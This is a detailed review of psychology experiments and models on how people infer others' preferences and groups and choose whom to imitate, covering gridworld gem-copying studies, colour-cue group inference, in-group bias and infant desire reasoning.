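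The guesses that participants made during learning might be more revealing. Each participant made 144, three for each of 48 issues. A participant who has grouped B with C should start to expect B to answer as C just did, and the resulting mistakes would show which groups the participant had in mind. The reviewers suggested looking for such mistakes, but the researchers hadn't analysed the guesses and pointed out that they had never asked participants to aim for accuracy.

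### Wanting the same thing and acting together

The researchers call the final decision an "ally choice", but A, B and C only state positions, and nobody in the task does anything together. People can want the same thing and still be rivals, like two candidates for one job. Parties in a coalition government work together even though they may want different things.

Having the same tastes and being on the same team can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose two diners like the same dishes and plan to share. They will order different things so that they can try both. A learner who groups people by similar choices would put them in different groups, although they have the same tastes and are on the same team.

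In *Theory of Minds* (2019), Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model that infers teams from joint action. They tested it on a hunting game with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. Catching a hare earns a hunter one point. A stag is worth 20 points, split between the hunters who catch it, but at least two must enter its square at the same moment. Stags run from nearby hunters, so a team has to corner them. All the hunters value the prey in the same way, and the observer has to work out who is cooperating with whom.

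The model represents the possible answers as Composable Team Hierarchies, which it builds from three operations. Best response finds the plan that gives one agent the most reward. Joint planning treats several agents as a single agent that maximises their total reward, and gives each member its part of the plan. The replace operation fixes some agents' behaviour and treats them as part of the environment, so the others can plan around them. To represent A competing against a team of B and C, for example, the model starts with some simple behaviour for A, finds the best joint plan for B and C against it, and then finds A's best response to that plan.

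The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer which hierarchy produced the hunters' moves, and the softmax rule allows for mistakes. A few moves can be enough, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a hunter can walk towards a hare or a stag. For a lone hunter, the hare is worth 1 and the stag is worth nothing, so with β at 1 the hunter walks towards the stag 27% of the time. A hunter on a team does so almost every time. Each step towards the stag multiplies the odds that the hunter is on a team by about 3.7, so three steps multiply them by about 51. In the clustering model, one agreement multiplies the odds of a shared group by only 1.5. Hunters on the same team may well walk in opposite directions as they close in on the stag, so similarity between their moves would be a poor guide to who is on a team.

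Thirty-seven participants watched nine scenes, each three moves long, and judged who was cooperating. In another experiment, they predicted the hunters' next moves. Shum and colleagues report that the model's inferences closely matched people's. The model gave every hierarchy in its set the same prior probability, so explaining people's judgments about teams in these scenes didn't require a prior that favours a few large groups.

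Teams also have an internal structure, which a list of members leaves out. Davis, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2026), in *Inferring the internal structure of groups through the integration of statistical learning*, studied how people infer this structure from a few interactions. Their model uses the Chinese restaurant process, but it groups people who interact with others in similar ways, then infers how the clusters relate to each other. Two junior employees might share a cluster because they take orders from the same manager, even if they never speak to each other and have nothing else in common.

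The model also includes assumptions about what each kind of interaction means. If Blue gives Grey an order and Grey accepts, Blue is probably senior to Grey. If Blue invites Grey out after work and Grey accepts, they are probably friends. The same pattern of arrows between people can therefore imply different structures, depending on whether the arrows represent orders, invitations or requests for advice.

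In the first of three experiments, 433 participants watched short animations in which five agents had eight interactions. Five agents make 20 ordered pairs, so each animation left at least 12 unobserved. Participants then rated the likelihood of each of four candidate structures. In the other two experiments, participants predicted behaviour after the structure had changed and judged how influence would spread. Davis and colleagues report that their model closely matched these judgments, and that simpler accounts based on surface cues could not explain them. An earlier paper, *Inferring the internal structure of social collectives*, tested a similar model by having participants sort agents by role or type.

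The researchers told these participants what kind of relationship to look for and, in the first experiment, gave them the candidate structures, so the results don't show that people would come up with the right structure by themselves. The participants also didn't belong to the groups they judged and never had to decide whom to copy.

The political task could involve either kind of inference. When C agrees with both B and the participant, the participant might conclude that B probably shares their views, or might see a majority forming and want to join it. When C sides with B against the participant, A might seem to have similar views or might just be the only available partner. The instructions favour the preference-based interpretation, because participants were asked which position they would choose and reminded that A and B knew the positions. An experimenter could test this by telling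 some participants that nobody would learn which position they had picked. If C's answers influenced these participants just as much, a wish to join the majority would be a less likely explanation.

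## Copying a stranger whose preferences were never compared with one's own

Dan had always agreed with Ann, but you had no choices of your own to compare with his. In 2023, Taylor-Davies and colleagues put participants in this position to test their idea that assuming people fall into types helps us choose which stranger to copy.

### The gems and the agents

The researchers recruited 150 adults in the UK to play a short online game in a gridworld, a small map made of square tiles. Players moved an avatar with the arrow keys and finished each level by collecting a coloured gem. The researchers assigned each player a utility function, which determined how many points that player earned for each of the seven kinds of gem. Players lost a point for every step, so detours lowered their score, and they received a penny for every five points.

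Each participant got one of two utility functions at random. Of the four simulated agents, Agents 1 and 3 had one function and Agents 2 and 4 had the other, and every agent always took the best route to the gem it valued most. The agents looked like geometric shapes, so participants couldn't choose whom to copy by age or social status, as people often do. For simplicity, the description from here on assumes that the participant has the same utility function as Agents 1 and 3, although about half the participants shared one with Agents 2 and 4 instead.

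At the start of each level, participants watched recordings of agents completing it. Everyone began with two learning levels before the experiment split into conditions. The researchers had told participants what the three gems in these levels were worth, so they could see that Agent 1 wanted what they wanted and Agent 2 didn't.

In one condition, 72 participants continued with Agents 1 and 2. In levels 3 and 4, the participants knew what the gems were worth but could see only the tiles near their own avatar. They saw which way each agent went, but not which gem it reached. In levels 5 and 6, they could see the whole map but didn't know what any of the new gems were worth.

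In the other condition, 78 participants watched two levels (7 and 8) without playing. Agents 3 and 4 appeared for the first time, and the gems were new. Agent 3 chose like Agent 1, and Agent 4 like Agent 2. Participants didn't know which of these gems they would have preferred, so they couldn't compare their own preferences with the new agents'. Agents 1 and 2 then left the game. In levels 9 and 10, participants saw Agents 3 and 4 choose from a third set of gems, also of unknown value, and had to choose a gem themselves.

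To decide whom a participant had copied, the researchers measured the average distance d between the participant's path and each agent's path, turned it into a similarity score of exp(−d), and picked the agent with the higher score. This method counts even participants who ignored both agents as copying one of them, but they should split about evenly between the two. A general liking for one gem's colour shouldn't favour the aligned agent either, because it would lead participants with one utility function towards that agent and those with the other away from it.

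| Level | Agents | Gems | Followed the aligned agent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Known | Known value, hidden location | 63 of 72 | 87.5% |
| 4 | Known | Known value, hidden location | 63 of 72 | 87.5% |
| 5 | Known | Unknown value | 50 of 72 | 69.4% |
| 6 | Known | Unknown value | 55 of 72 | 76.4% |
| 9 | New | Unknown value | 52 of 78 | 66.7% |
| 10 | New | Unknown value | 41 of 78 | 52.6% |

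Chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these results except the last, which is close to an even split.

The paper gives slightly different percentages for levels 9 and 10, 65.8% and 53.2%. These equal 52 and 42 out of 79, and the printed p-values (0.003 and 0.41) also fit 79 participants. The paper's counts of written explanations add up to 151 people rather than 150, so the researchers probably included one extra participant in some calculations. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

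### Known agents and hidden gems

The result with hidden gems is the largest, but it provides little evidence that people compare utility functions. If you want gem A and remember that Agent 1 collected gem A before, you can follow Agent 1 to find another. You only have to predict where Agent 1 is going, and it doesn't matter whether the two of you have similar preferences in general.

These data also seem to appear in two papers. Taylor-Davies and colleagues report in the first experiment of their 2025 paper that participants followed the aligned agent on 126 of 144 hidden paths, which is the sum of the 2023 experiment's two counts of 63 out of 72. The number of recruits, the payments and the average duration of 7 minutes 55 seconds also match. The later paper describes an experiment without separate conditions, but 150 people making two choices each would have produced 300 choices rather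 than 144. The two papers almost certainly report the same dataset, so it should count only once as evidence.

The second experiment of the 2025 paper replicated the result with a new sample of 150 people, who watched two agents choose between visible items and then chose between mystery boxes themselves. They followed the aligned agent 414 times out of 600 (69%), which is well above chance but far below 87.5%. The task was probably harder, because the items varied in both colour and shape and participants had to discover their own preferences by collecting items.

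### Known agents and new gems

Remembering who collected what doesn't help with gems that nobody has seen before. To copy Agent 1 in levels 5 and 6, a participant had to assume that an agent who agreed with them about three gems would also agree about others. The gems were coloured tokens, so nothing about them suggested that liking one went with liking another. Participants who copied Agent 1 must have already held this assumption, much as the traveller does when copying a friend's order.

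Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that even very similar people disagree about some things, and suggest that people may transfer what they learn more readily between domains that have more in common. They didn't test this, and their experiment only tested transfer from gems to other gems.

Habit could also explain part of the result. Most of these participants had just followed Agent 1 along two hidden paths and collected the better gem both times. They could have kept following it because that had worked, without thinking about what Agent 1 wanted.

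### New agents

Habit is a less plausible explanation for level 9, because participants had never followed Agent 3 or Agent 4 before. This level is the experiment's best test of whether people can choose between strangers without direct evidence that either is aligned with them. Participants followed the aligned agent 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: about 56% to 76%).

The share of people who followed the aligned agent was 3 percentage points lower here than in level 5, give or take about 15 points. We might expect people to do worse here, since they had to take the additional step of connecting themselves to Agent 3 through Agent 1, but the experiment is too small to show how much worse.

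The number of participants who followed the aligned agent fell from 52 in level 9 to 41 in level 10, so at least 11 people must have switched to the misaligned agent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues think that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't collected the first time. This is possible, because both levels used the same two gems. The experiment had only seven gems, and three of them appeared in the learning levels, which left one new pair for levels 7 and 8 and another for levels 9 and 10. If everyone was equally likely to switch, a switching rate of 42% would produce the observed count.

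But curiosity should also have affected level 6, at least if it had the same gems as level 5. Level 6 was the last level for participants in that condition, just as level 10 was for the others, yet the number who followed the aligned agent rose from 50 to 55. Perhaps participants trusted the new agents less and so were more willing to experiment. The researchers could check the curiosity explanation by looking at individual participants. If it is right, people who copied the misaligned agent in level 9 would often have switched too.

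Even if curiosity explains the fall, level 10 doesn't test the same thing again, because by then participants had collected one of the two gems and could choose using its value, without relying on either agent. The evidence that people transfer their choice to new agents therefore consists of one decision from each of 78 people. The first experiment in the 2025 paper covers only the hidden paths, so it doesn't add to this evidence.

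### How many participants made the connection

After the game, participants wrote a short explanation of their choices. The researchers removed the labels showing each participant's condition, then noted which strategies people mentioned. Only 16 of the 78 participants who saw the new agents said they followed the one that resembled the agent they had sided with earlier. Across both conditions, 53 people mentioned choosing at random. The researchers conclude that many participants had misunderstood the task or weren't motivated to do it well.

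Random choices can't explain the result in level 9, because they push the share of people who follow the aligned agent towards 50%. But the result is compatible with only about one participant in five making the connection. If the 16 people who described the strategy all followed the aligned agent and the other 62 guessed, we would expect about 47 people in total to follow it. In fact 52 did, and a gap this size could easily be chance.

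The true proportion could be higher, since people can notice a resemblance and act on it without mentioning it afterwards. Participants who wrote that they chose at random might also have meant only the levels with unknown gems, where guessing is understandable. If we ignore what participants wrote and assume that some always followed the aligned agent while the rest guessed, a third of all participants would have to make the connection to produce a share of 67%.

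Participants who described the strategy scored 155 points on average, compared with 135 for the others in their condition. This is weak evidence that they followed the strategy deliberately, because anyone who followed the aligned agent for any reason would tend to collect more valuable gems.

### Similar tastes or better judgment

As with the film choices, participants might have copied agents who seemed to have good judgment rather than similar tastes. If participants believed some gems were worth more to everyone, Agent 1 would seem good at the game, and so would Agent 3, which made similar choices. These participants would copy the same agents at every level as participants who reasoned about preferences.

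Taylor-Davies and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that the agents were equally capable but might prefer different gems. They say future versions should separate the two explanations more explicitly. An instruction helps only if participants read and believe it, and they report that many of these participants hadn't understood the task. The agents' efficient routes might have suggested that they were equally good at navigating, but participants could still have thought that some were better at judging gems.

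Showing participants the agents' scores would be one solution. If Agent 2 earned as many points from its gem as Agent 1 did from a different one, participants would have little reason to think Agent 2 was incompetent, and they would have direct evidence that the same gem could be worth different amounts to different agents.

### Whether the choice depends on types

The researchers attribute the result in level 9 to a bias towards types, but they didn't fit a clustering model, or any other model of how participants might have connected the agents. We can still work out what the clustering model predicts if we treat each level as a choice between two gems and assume that the participant agrees with Agent 1 and disagrees with Agent 2 in both learning levels. With the same Beta(½,½) prior as before and α = 1, the probability that the participant shares a group with Agent 3 is 0.56, compared with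 0.19 for Agent 4. A participant who chose in proportion to these probabilities would copy Agent 3 75% of the time, or 67% with α = 5.

The second figure matches the observed share, but this isn't strong support for the model. Nobody fixed α in advance, and if many participants were guessing, the rest must have followed the aligned agent much more than 67% of the time. Participants could also favour Agent 3 by a simpler rule that doesn't involve types, reasoning that Agent 3 acts like Agent 1 and that Agent 1 shares their preferences. More generally, correlations between individual agents' choices are enough to support the transfer.

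Participants might also have been avoiding Agent 4 rather than seeking out Agent 3. Agent 4 had chosen like Agent 2, who disagreed with them, and someone who wanted to avoid Agent 4's gem would take Agent 3's. The clustering model doesn't predict this kind of avoidance, as the example of Eve showed. Adding a third new agent, unlike either of the first two, would help separate these motives, because participants who were only avoiding Agent 4 would have no reason to prefer Agent 3 to this agent.

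The paper's main argument for types is that they save effort, because a type can serve as a compressed summary of what someone wants. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023) develop a related idea in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, also using selective imitation as their example. They treat how much a learner represents about other agents as a trade-off between the usefulness of the information and the effort of representing it.

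In this experiment, however, grouping agents into types would have saved participants very little effort. There were only four agents, and participants never had to choose between more than two of them, so they could easily have remembered each agent separately. That would be much harder with twenty agents, and someone who relied on types should start to mix up agents of the same type while still remembering which type each choice came from.

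## Learning what a visible group marker says about preferences

In the 2023 experiment, participants could connect a new agent to a familiar one only because they had watched both make choices. We often have to judge strangers before seeing them choose anything, but we can usually notice something about them, such as their clothes or accent. If people with a similar look or accent have tended to like certain things, the stranger probably likes those things too.

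Taylor-Davies and colleagues built a model of this inference in 2025 and tested it in two experiments with coloured avatars. The colour is a group cue, a visible marker that may or may not signal a latent group, and the learner has to find out whether and how it relates to preferences. A band T-shirt, for example, is good evidence about someone's taste in music but almost none about their taste in food.

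### From groups to colours and choices

In the model, each person belongs to one latent group. Each group has its own typical preferences and colour, which influence but don't fully determine each member's utility function and colour. Each person chooses between the available items according to the softmax rule. The learner sees the items, the people's colours and their choices, and has to infer the groups from them.

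Colour and preference are related only through the group, so if you already know someone's group, knowing their exact shade doesn't help you predict what they like.

Unlike the 2017 clustering model, the cue model includes utilities and labels as well as choices. A learner who infers utilities can give little weight to a choice almost anyone would make.

Like the clustering model, the cue model allows for any number of groups, but its prior is written as a stick-breaking process. A stick of length 1 represents the whole population. The process breaks off a random fraction as the first group's share, then breaks a random fraction off the remainder for the second group, and so on indefinitely. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the first three groups get 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the population on average. With α = 5, they get about 17%, 14%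 and 12%.

The stick-breaking process is another form of the Chinese restaurant process. It generates each group's share of the population, while the Chinese restaurant process assigns people to groups one at a time. In both, the prior probability that two people share a group is 1/(1 + α).

### Predicting what a red stranger wants

To predict a stranger's utility function U from their colour, the learner considers every group that the stranger might belong to:

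p(U | colour) = Σ p(U | group) × p(group | colour)

The sum runs over the groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and everyone is either red or blue. In the first group, 90% of people are red and 80% prefer yellow items to green ones. In the second, 10% are red and 20% prefer yellow. A red stranger belongs to the first group with probability 0.9, so they prefer yellow with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For a blue stranger, the probability is 0.26.

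A learner who prefers yellow should therefore copy the red stranger, even if the learner is blue. Once the learner knows what each group tends to prefer, its own colour doesn't affect whom it should copy.

The cue is useful only if colour predicts the group well and the group predicts the preference well. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second were red, a red stranger would prefer yellow with probability 0.56. If half of each group preferred yellow, the probability would be 0.5 however well colour predicted the group.

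The cue also matters much less once the stranger has chosen something. Suppose people pick their preferred colour of item 90% of the time, and the red stranger picks green. The probability that this stranger prefers yellow then drops from 0.74 to 0.24.

To decide whom to copy, the learner gives each demonstrator a weight equal to the expected similarity between the demonstrator's utility function and its own, with more emphasis on features that matter more to the learner. It then applies the softmax rule to these weights. In this paper β measures noise, so the rule divides by it. If our learner cares only about yellow and green, the weights are 0.37 for the red stranger and 0.13 for the blue one. The learner therefore copies the red stranger 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and 77% when β is 0.2.

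### Five strategies

The paper lists five strategies that participants might use. The table shows what each predicts when both demonstrators are strangers who each have a colour. In Experiment 2 the participant cares about one feature of the items, and in Experiment 3 about two.

| Strategy | Evidence it uses | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | None | No preference | No preference |
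| Rational dyadic | That agent's own past choices | No preference | No preference |
| Naïve cue-based | Whether the agent's colour matches the learner's | Copies its own colour | Copies its own colour for both features |
| Rational cue-based | Past choices, and what each colour has signalled | Copies the colour that signals its preference, if either does | Switches colour with the feature |
| Agreement frequency | How often agents of each colour have agreed with the learner | Same as rational cue-based | Copies the same colour for both features |

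The naïve strategy is a simple form of in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. It needs no information about what anyone likes. The agreement-frequency strategy uses people's choices only to keep a running total for each colour, so the learner never works out what members of a group want.

### Experiment 2: colours that help, mislead or don't matter

In the first part of Experiment 2, described in the previous section, 150 participants learned their own preferences and then chose between two familiar agents, both grey. Each item was a yellow or green circle or triangle, and each participant's utility function depended on only colour or only shape.

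Participants next saw the coloured agents, whose shades ranged from red to blue, with one latent group towards each end of the spectrum. They watched four of these agents, two from each group, choose between visible items. Two new agents, one from each group, then each went to a mystery box, and the participant had to pick one of the boxes. The researchers never told participants that there were groups.

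In some conditions the two groups differed on the feature the participant cared about, and in others on the feature the participant didn't care about. The participant's own avatar was either grey or the colour of one of the groups.

| Groups | Participant's own colour | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Grey | 63 of 120 | 0.525 |
| Irrelevant | Arbitrary | 57 of 120 | 0.475 |
| Relevant | Grey | 98 of 124 | 0.790 |
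| Relevant | Same as the aligned group | 91 of 116 | 0.784 |
| Relevant | Same as the other group | 83 of 120 | 0.692 |

When the groups were relevant, the share is the proportion of choices that followed the aligned agent. When the groups were irrelevant, neither agent was a better guide than the other, and the paper reports the share for the group it arbitrarily labels as the participant's.

The last row is the most informative, because participants who followed their own colour there would have copied the wrong agent. In-group bias therefore predicts that they would follow the aligned agent less than half the time, but they followed it 69% of the time. In-group bias also can't explain the preference of the grey participants in the third row, who had no colour to match.

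Across the three relevant conditions, 90 people made 360 choices and followed the aligned agent in 76% of them. This is much better evidence than the 2023 experiment provided, with one useful decision from each of 78 people. The 90 participants had never seen either demonstrator choose between visible items, so they had no direct evidence that the agent they copied shared their preferences, though they did have direct evidence about other agents of similar colours.

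The researchers also tested simple rules, such as copying the first agent shown, going to the nearest item, or alternating between directions. In the relevant conditions, the rational model predicted most participants' choices at least as well as any alternative. Participants whose choices fitted the model better also scored more points, but the design largely guarantees this, because the model picks the agent whose item is worth more to the participant.

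### Why a misleading colour might still matter

Participants with a misleading colour followed the aligned agent about 10 percentage points less often than those in the other two relevant conditions. The difference could be due to chance, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were reluctant to go against the group they seemed to belong to.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't require loyalty, is that participants counted themselves as evidence about the groups. A learner's own colour is irrelevant if they already know the groups, but participants were still learning about them from only four agents. A blue participant who prefers yellow is further evidence that blue people can like yellow. The published cue rule uses only the other agents, but we can work out what would happen if learners counted themselves too.

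Suppose a learner who prefers yellow has seen two red agents who also prefer it and two blue agents who prefer green. The table assumes α = 1 and a Beta(½,½) prior on each group's mix of colours and on its mix of preferences.

| Learner's own colour | Red stranger prefers yellow | Blue stranger prefers yellow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Red | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
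| Blue | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The blue learner should still copy the red stranger, but with less confidence. We would therefore expect some weakening in the misleading condition from an ideal learner who treats itself as one more data point. The calculation also predicts a small advantage for participants with the matching colour over those with a grey avatar. The experiment didn't show this advantage, but was too small to detect it reliably.

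An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing participants many more agents. After a participant had seen forty agents, their own case would hardly affect the inference, but a reluctance to go against their group could remain.

### Experiment 3: a different group for each feature

In Experiment 2, the right group to copy stayed the same throughout. Participants could have counted how often each colour agreed with them and copied the colour with the higher count.

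Experiment 3 tested this with 60 new participants. Red agents preferred yellow items and circles, and blue agents preferred green items and triangles. Each participant agreed with one group about colour and with the other about shape. Before each choice, the researchers told participants whether the two hidden items differed in colour or shape. This description assumes a participant who likes yellow and triangles, who should therefore copy red agents when the items differ in colour and blue agents when they differ in shape.

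During the learning levels, participants saw three choices between colours and two between shapes. Our participant would therefore have agreed with red agents three times and with blue agents twice. Someone who relied on these totals would copy red agents for both colour and shape.

| Participant's own colour | Followed the right group for colour | Followed the right group for shape |
|---|---|---|
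| Grey | 63 of 87 (0.724) | 60 of 87 (0.690) |
| Blue | 55 of 90 (0.611) | 68 of 90 (0.756) |

Participants changed which group they copied depending on the feature. This rules out the agreement-frequency strategy and any other strategy of always copying the same group. Someone who did that would be right about one feature and wrong about the other, averaging 50%. A mixture of participants, some always copying red and others always copying blue, would also average 50%. Grey participants actually averaged 71%, and blue participants averaged 68%.

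Blue participants did a little worse than grey ones on colour and a little better on shape. They may have been drawn towards their own colour, but we would also expect this result if they counted themselves as evidence, because a blue person who likes yellow and triangles fits the pattern for shape but not the one for colour.

Participants might also have switched because they kept a more careful tally, remembering that they agreed with red agents about colour and with blue agents about shape. Taylor-Davies and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it, because they think it contains the same association between groups and preferences as their own model. It does, but it doesn't require participants to infer utilities. A test could use boxes that differ in both features, with participants who care much more about one feature than the other. Participants who only counted agreements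 would often pick the wrong agent, because the count doesn't include how much each feature matters.

Outside this kind of game, people also change which group they follow depending on the subject. In *The cost of social influence*, Cunningham, Hutchison and colleagues (2023) gave 265 adults difficult multiple-choice questions on stereotypically masculine subjects, such as engineering, and stereotypically feminine ones, such as care. A man's photograph appeared beside one wrong answer and a woman's beside another. The adults were more likely to copy the man on masculine subjects and the woman on feminine ones. In a separate experiment with 69 adolescents, boys tended to copy the man on both kinds of subject.

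These participants were probably judging who would know the answer rather than who shared their tastes, so the experiment supports only the general idea that people learn what a marker is useful for. It also shows that relying on a marker can make people less accurate. The correct answer never had a face beside it, and the adults got only 16% of the questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

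### In-group bias with arbitrary groups

Experiments 2 and 3 are evidence that in-group bias doesn't fully explain whom people copy, but other experiments have found a clear bias. *Copy the In-group* (Montrey and Shultz, 2021) reports such a bias with groups that were just as arbitrary as the red and blue ones.

Participants in their experiments played a game in which a rabbit hid in one of two nests. Between rounds, it stayed where it was 90% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two colour-coded groups and told them which. In each of 20 rounds, a participant picked some earlier players to observe, could pay for a machine that gave an unreliable hint, and then guessed the nest. The rabbit was in the same place for both groups, so participants gained nothing by favouring either group when choosing whom to observe.

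When the 324 people analysed in the first experiment agreed with a player they had observed, that player belonged to their own group 62% of the time. This bias towards their own group appeared even in people who had said that their group was no more reliable than the other. In the second experiment, it appeared even in people who rated the other group as more competent. Everyone in the game wanted to find the same rabbit, so expecting group members to share preferences can't justify the bias, though a habit formed in other situations might produce it.

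The bias was larger when participants could observe fewer people. Their own group accounted for 71% of agreements when they observed one person per round and 56% when they observed four. Part of this decline comes from the design, because only three members of each group were available and anyone who observed four people had to include at least one from the other group. But participants who observed three people could still have observed only their own group, and their share was already down to 60%.

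Taylor-Davies and colleagues argue that random colour groups can't be the only reason the in-group model failed in their own experiments, since Montrey and Shultz found a bias with such groups. The argument is fair, but the two games differed in other ways that could matter. Montrey and Shultz announced the groups, whereas participants in the 2025 experiments had to notice them. Montrey and Shultz also let participants choose whom to observe, and participants observed their own group 61% of the time. These choices accounted for much of the copying bias, though some remained after the researchers controlled for them. In the gridworld, participants always saw both demonstrators, so a bias couldn't arise in this way.

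The best comparison is the condition of Experiment 2 in which the groups were irrelevant and participants had an arbitrary colour. Copying their own colour would have left them no worse off on average, but they showed no sign of favouring it, choosing it 47.5% of the time. If all 120 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 56%. But each participant made four of these choices, and the interval would be wider if people tended to repeat their choices. If everyone made the same choice all four times, it would run from about 30% to 65%. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest in-group bias.

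In-group bias and rational inference may also operate together. Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose a model that adds an in-group weight to the weight from inferred preferences. The in-group weight would matter more when groups are well established and less when there is good evidence about what their members want. In their experiments, the groups were new and the evidence was clear, so the in-group weight stayed small. *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias* (Bischofberger, Saulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some support. It found that learning from outcomes weakened the in-group bias in whom people approached but left the bias in their impressions unchanged.

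The same model might explain why people have an in-group bias. If members of a group usually share preferences, copying one's own group takes less effort than working out what everyone wants, and would often lead to the same choice. People could stop copying when it started to lead to bad choices.

### When favouring one's own group pays

*The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (Smaldino and Pérez Velilla, 2025) uses simulations to study when a bias toward learning from similar people should evolve. The simulated population has two groups, each with its own best behaviour. Individuals can learn by trial and error, which is unreliable, or copy someone from the previous generation. Each individual has a visible marker that may or may not indicate its group, and an inherited tendency to ignore people with a different marker.

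When the two best behaviours were far apart, copying people at random did badly, and selection acted against it. If the markers were reliable, the population evolved a strong tendency to ignore people with the other marker, and copying became worthwhile again. Ignoring people based on their markers brought no benefit when the markers were unrelated to the groups.

The benefit was smaller for a minority. Each learner considered only a few candidates, most of whom belonged to the majority, so a minority learner who ignored everyone with the other marker could end up with nobody to copy. It would help such a learner to know on which subjects the majority's behaviour also works for them, as participants in Experiment 3 seemed to learn. The simulated individuals couldn't learn this, because they inherited one fixed tendency that applied to every subject.

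In *When is Similarity-biased Social Learning Adaptive?*, Saunders (2022) warns against assuming that humans have a universal, evolved tendency to copy similar people. In his model, small changes to the assumptions about social roles, starting conditions or population structure could remove the advantage of doing so. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla reply that the individuals in his model already interacted mostly with people like themselves, so copying the most successful of these people was often enough, and a further preference for similar people added little.

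These simulations concern what works for different people rather than what they like, but as in the cue model, a marker helps a learner choose whom to copy only to the extent that it predicts something relevant to the choice. Unlike a learner with a fixed in-group bias, a learner using the cue model checks whether the marker is predictive.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The experiments made this checking easy because there were two groups, their colours lay towards opposite ends of one spectrum, and agents chose between items that differed in obvious ways. Real groups overlap and change, and their members often choose for reasons that an observer can't see. Participants also had no history with red or blue agents. This kept existing stereotypes out of the experiment, but it makes it hard to know how quickly people would revise a belief about a religion or a nationality.

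People may learn differently about familiar groups in ways that the model leaves out. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* describes earlier findings that people often see a selfish act as self-serving when a member of their own group does it, but as hostile when an outsider does. People also tend to think that outsiders are more alike than members of their own group are. A learner in the cue model who believed this would assume a smaller variance within the other group and generalise too readily from one outsider to the next.

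The comparison between strategies is mostly qualitative. The researchers fixed β at 0.5 for every model instead of estimating it from participants' choices. Because the strategies produce weights on different scales, the same β makes choices more deterministic under some strategies than under others. If we apply the paper's similarity measure as written, a learner who knew which stranger shared its one relevant preference would still copy that stranger only 73% of the time, while participants reached 79% in one condition and 78% in another. The rational model's support comes from participants' preferences changing direction when it predicted they would, and that prediction doesn't depend on β.

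The significance tests treat every choice as independent, though each participant made several. This doesn't matter much for most of the results. In the misleading condition of Experiment 2, for example, the share would still be about two standard errors above one half if each of the 30 participants' choices together carried only as much information as one choice. The weakest result is the 61% for blue participants choosing by colour in Experiment 3. The paper reports a p-value of 0.026, but a two-tailed test on 55 out of 90 choices gives about 0.045, and a correlation of only 0.1 between a participant's choices would raise that above 0.05.

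As in the 2023 experiment, some participants may have been guessing while others always copied the right agent. If so, an average of about 70% would mean that only 40% of people had worked out what the colours meant, and an average of 79% would mean that 58% had.

It is also unclear whether these participants inferred groups at all. They could have learned directly that redder agents tend to like yellow. If they inferred two groups, a bright red stranger and a slightly purplish one who both clearly belonged to the red group should have seemed about equally likely to prefer yellow. If they relied on redness itself, the bright red stranger should have seemed more likely to prefer it. The agents' shades varied within each group, so the existing data might contain some evidence of which they did, but the paper doesn't report that analysis.

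## How young children generalise preferences from one person to another

The adults who followed red or blue agents had spent decades dealing with groups, so we can learn little from their choices about why people assume that others fall into types. Infants have met far fewer people, and psychologists have tested what infants assume about a new person's preferences. These studies also matter for the model of copying, because a learner must realise that preferences differ before it can look for people who share its own. Taylor-Davies and colleagues rely partly on studies of children for evidence that people can infer what others want.

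### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave 81 fourteen-month-olds and 78 eighteen-month-olds a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. As expected, 93% of the children preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. In the matched condition she showed pleasure at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and in the mismatched condition she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

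| Age | Condition | Children who offered food | Offered the food she liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Matched | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 14 months | Mismatched | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| 18 months | Matched | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months | Mismatched | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The younger children mostly offered crackers, whichever food the experimenter had liked. The older ones mostly offered the food she had liked, even when they preferred the other.

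The result for fourteen-month-olds depends on very few children, because 68% offered nothing. This was more common in the mismatched condition (81%) than in the matched one (54%). Only eight children responded in the mismatched condition, and seven of them offered crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of those who offered nothing were puzzled by an adult who liked broccoli. If so, these children had noticed that her tastes differed from theirs, and the eight who responded may not be typical.

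Some of the older children hadn't made the change either. In the mismatched condition, those younger than about 18.3 months offered crackers half the time, no better than guessing, while the rest offered them only 8% of the time.

It's also unclear what the younger children were assuming. They might have thought that everyone wants what they themselves want, or that crackers are better food. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, point out that both beliefs lead to the same behaviour in this test.

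### Training infants with adults who disagree

Doan and colleagues tried to make the change happen earlier by showing infants that people disagree. They gave 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months a version of the broccoli test in which the experimenter always liked the food the infant didn't prefer. Fifteen passed, and the other 40 went on to training, 20 in each of two conditions.

During training, two experimenters reacted to toy animals and toy vehicles on three occasions. In one condition, one experimenter liked the animals and the other liked the vehicles, while in the other, both liked the same toys. The second experimenter also tasted a new pair of foods, disagreeing with the infant in the first condition and agreeing in the second. The infants then repeated the mismatched test with other foods, once straight after training and once the next day.

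| What infants saw in training | Passed straight after | Passed the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters who disagreed | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Experimenters who agreed | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Some infants who failed the first test would have passed a later one by luck, but this applies equally to both conditions. The difference on the second day is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.025 on an exact test).

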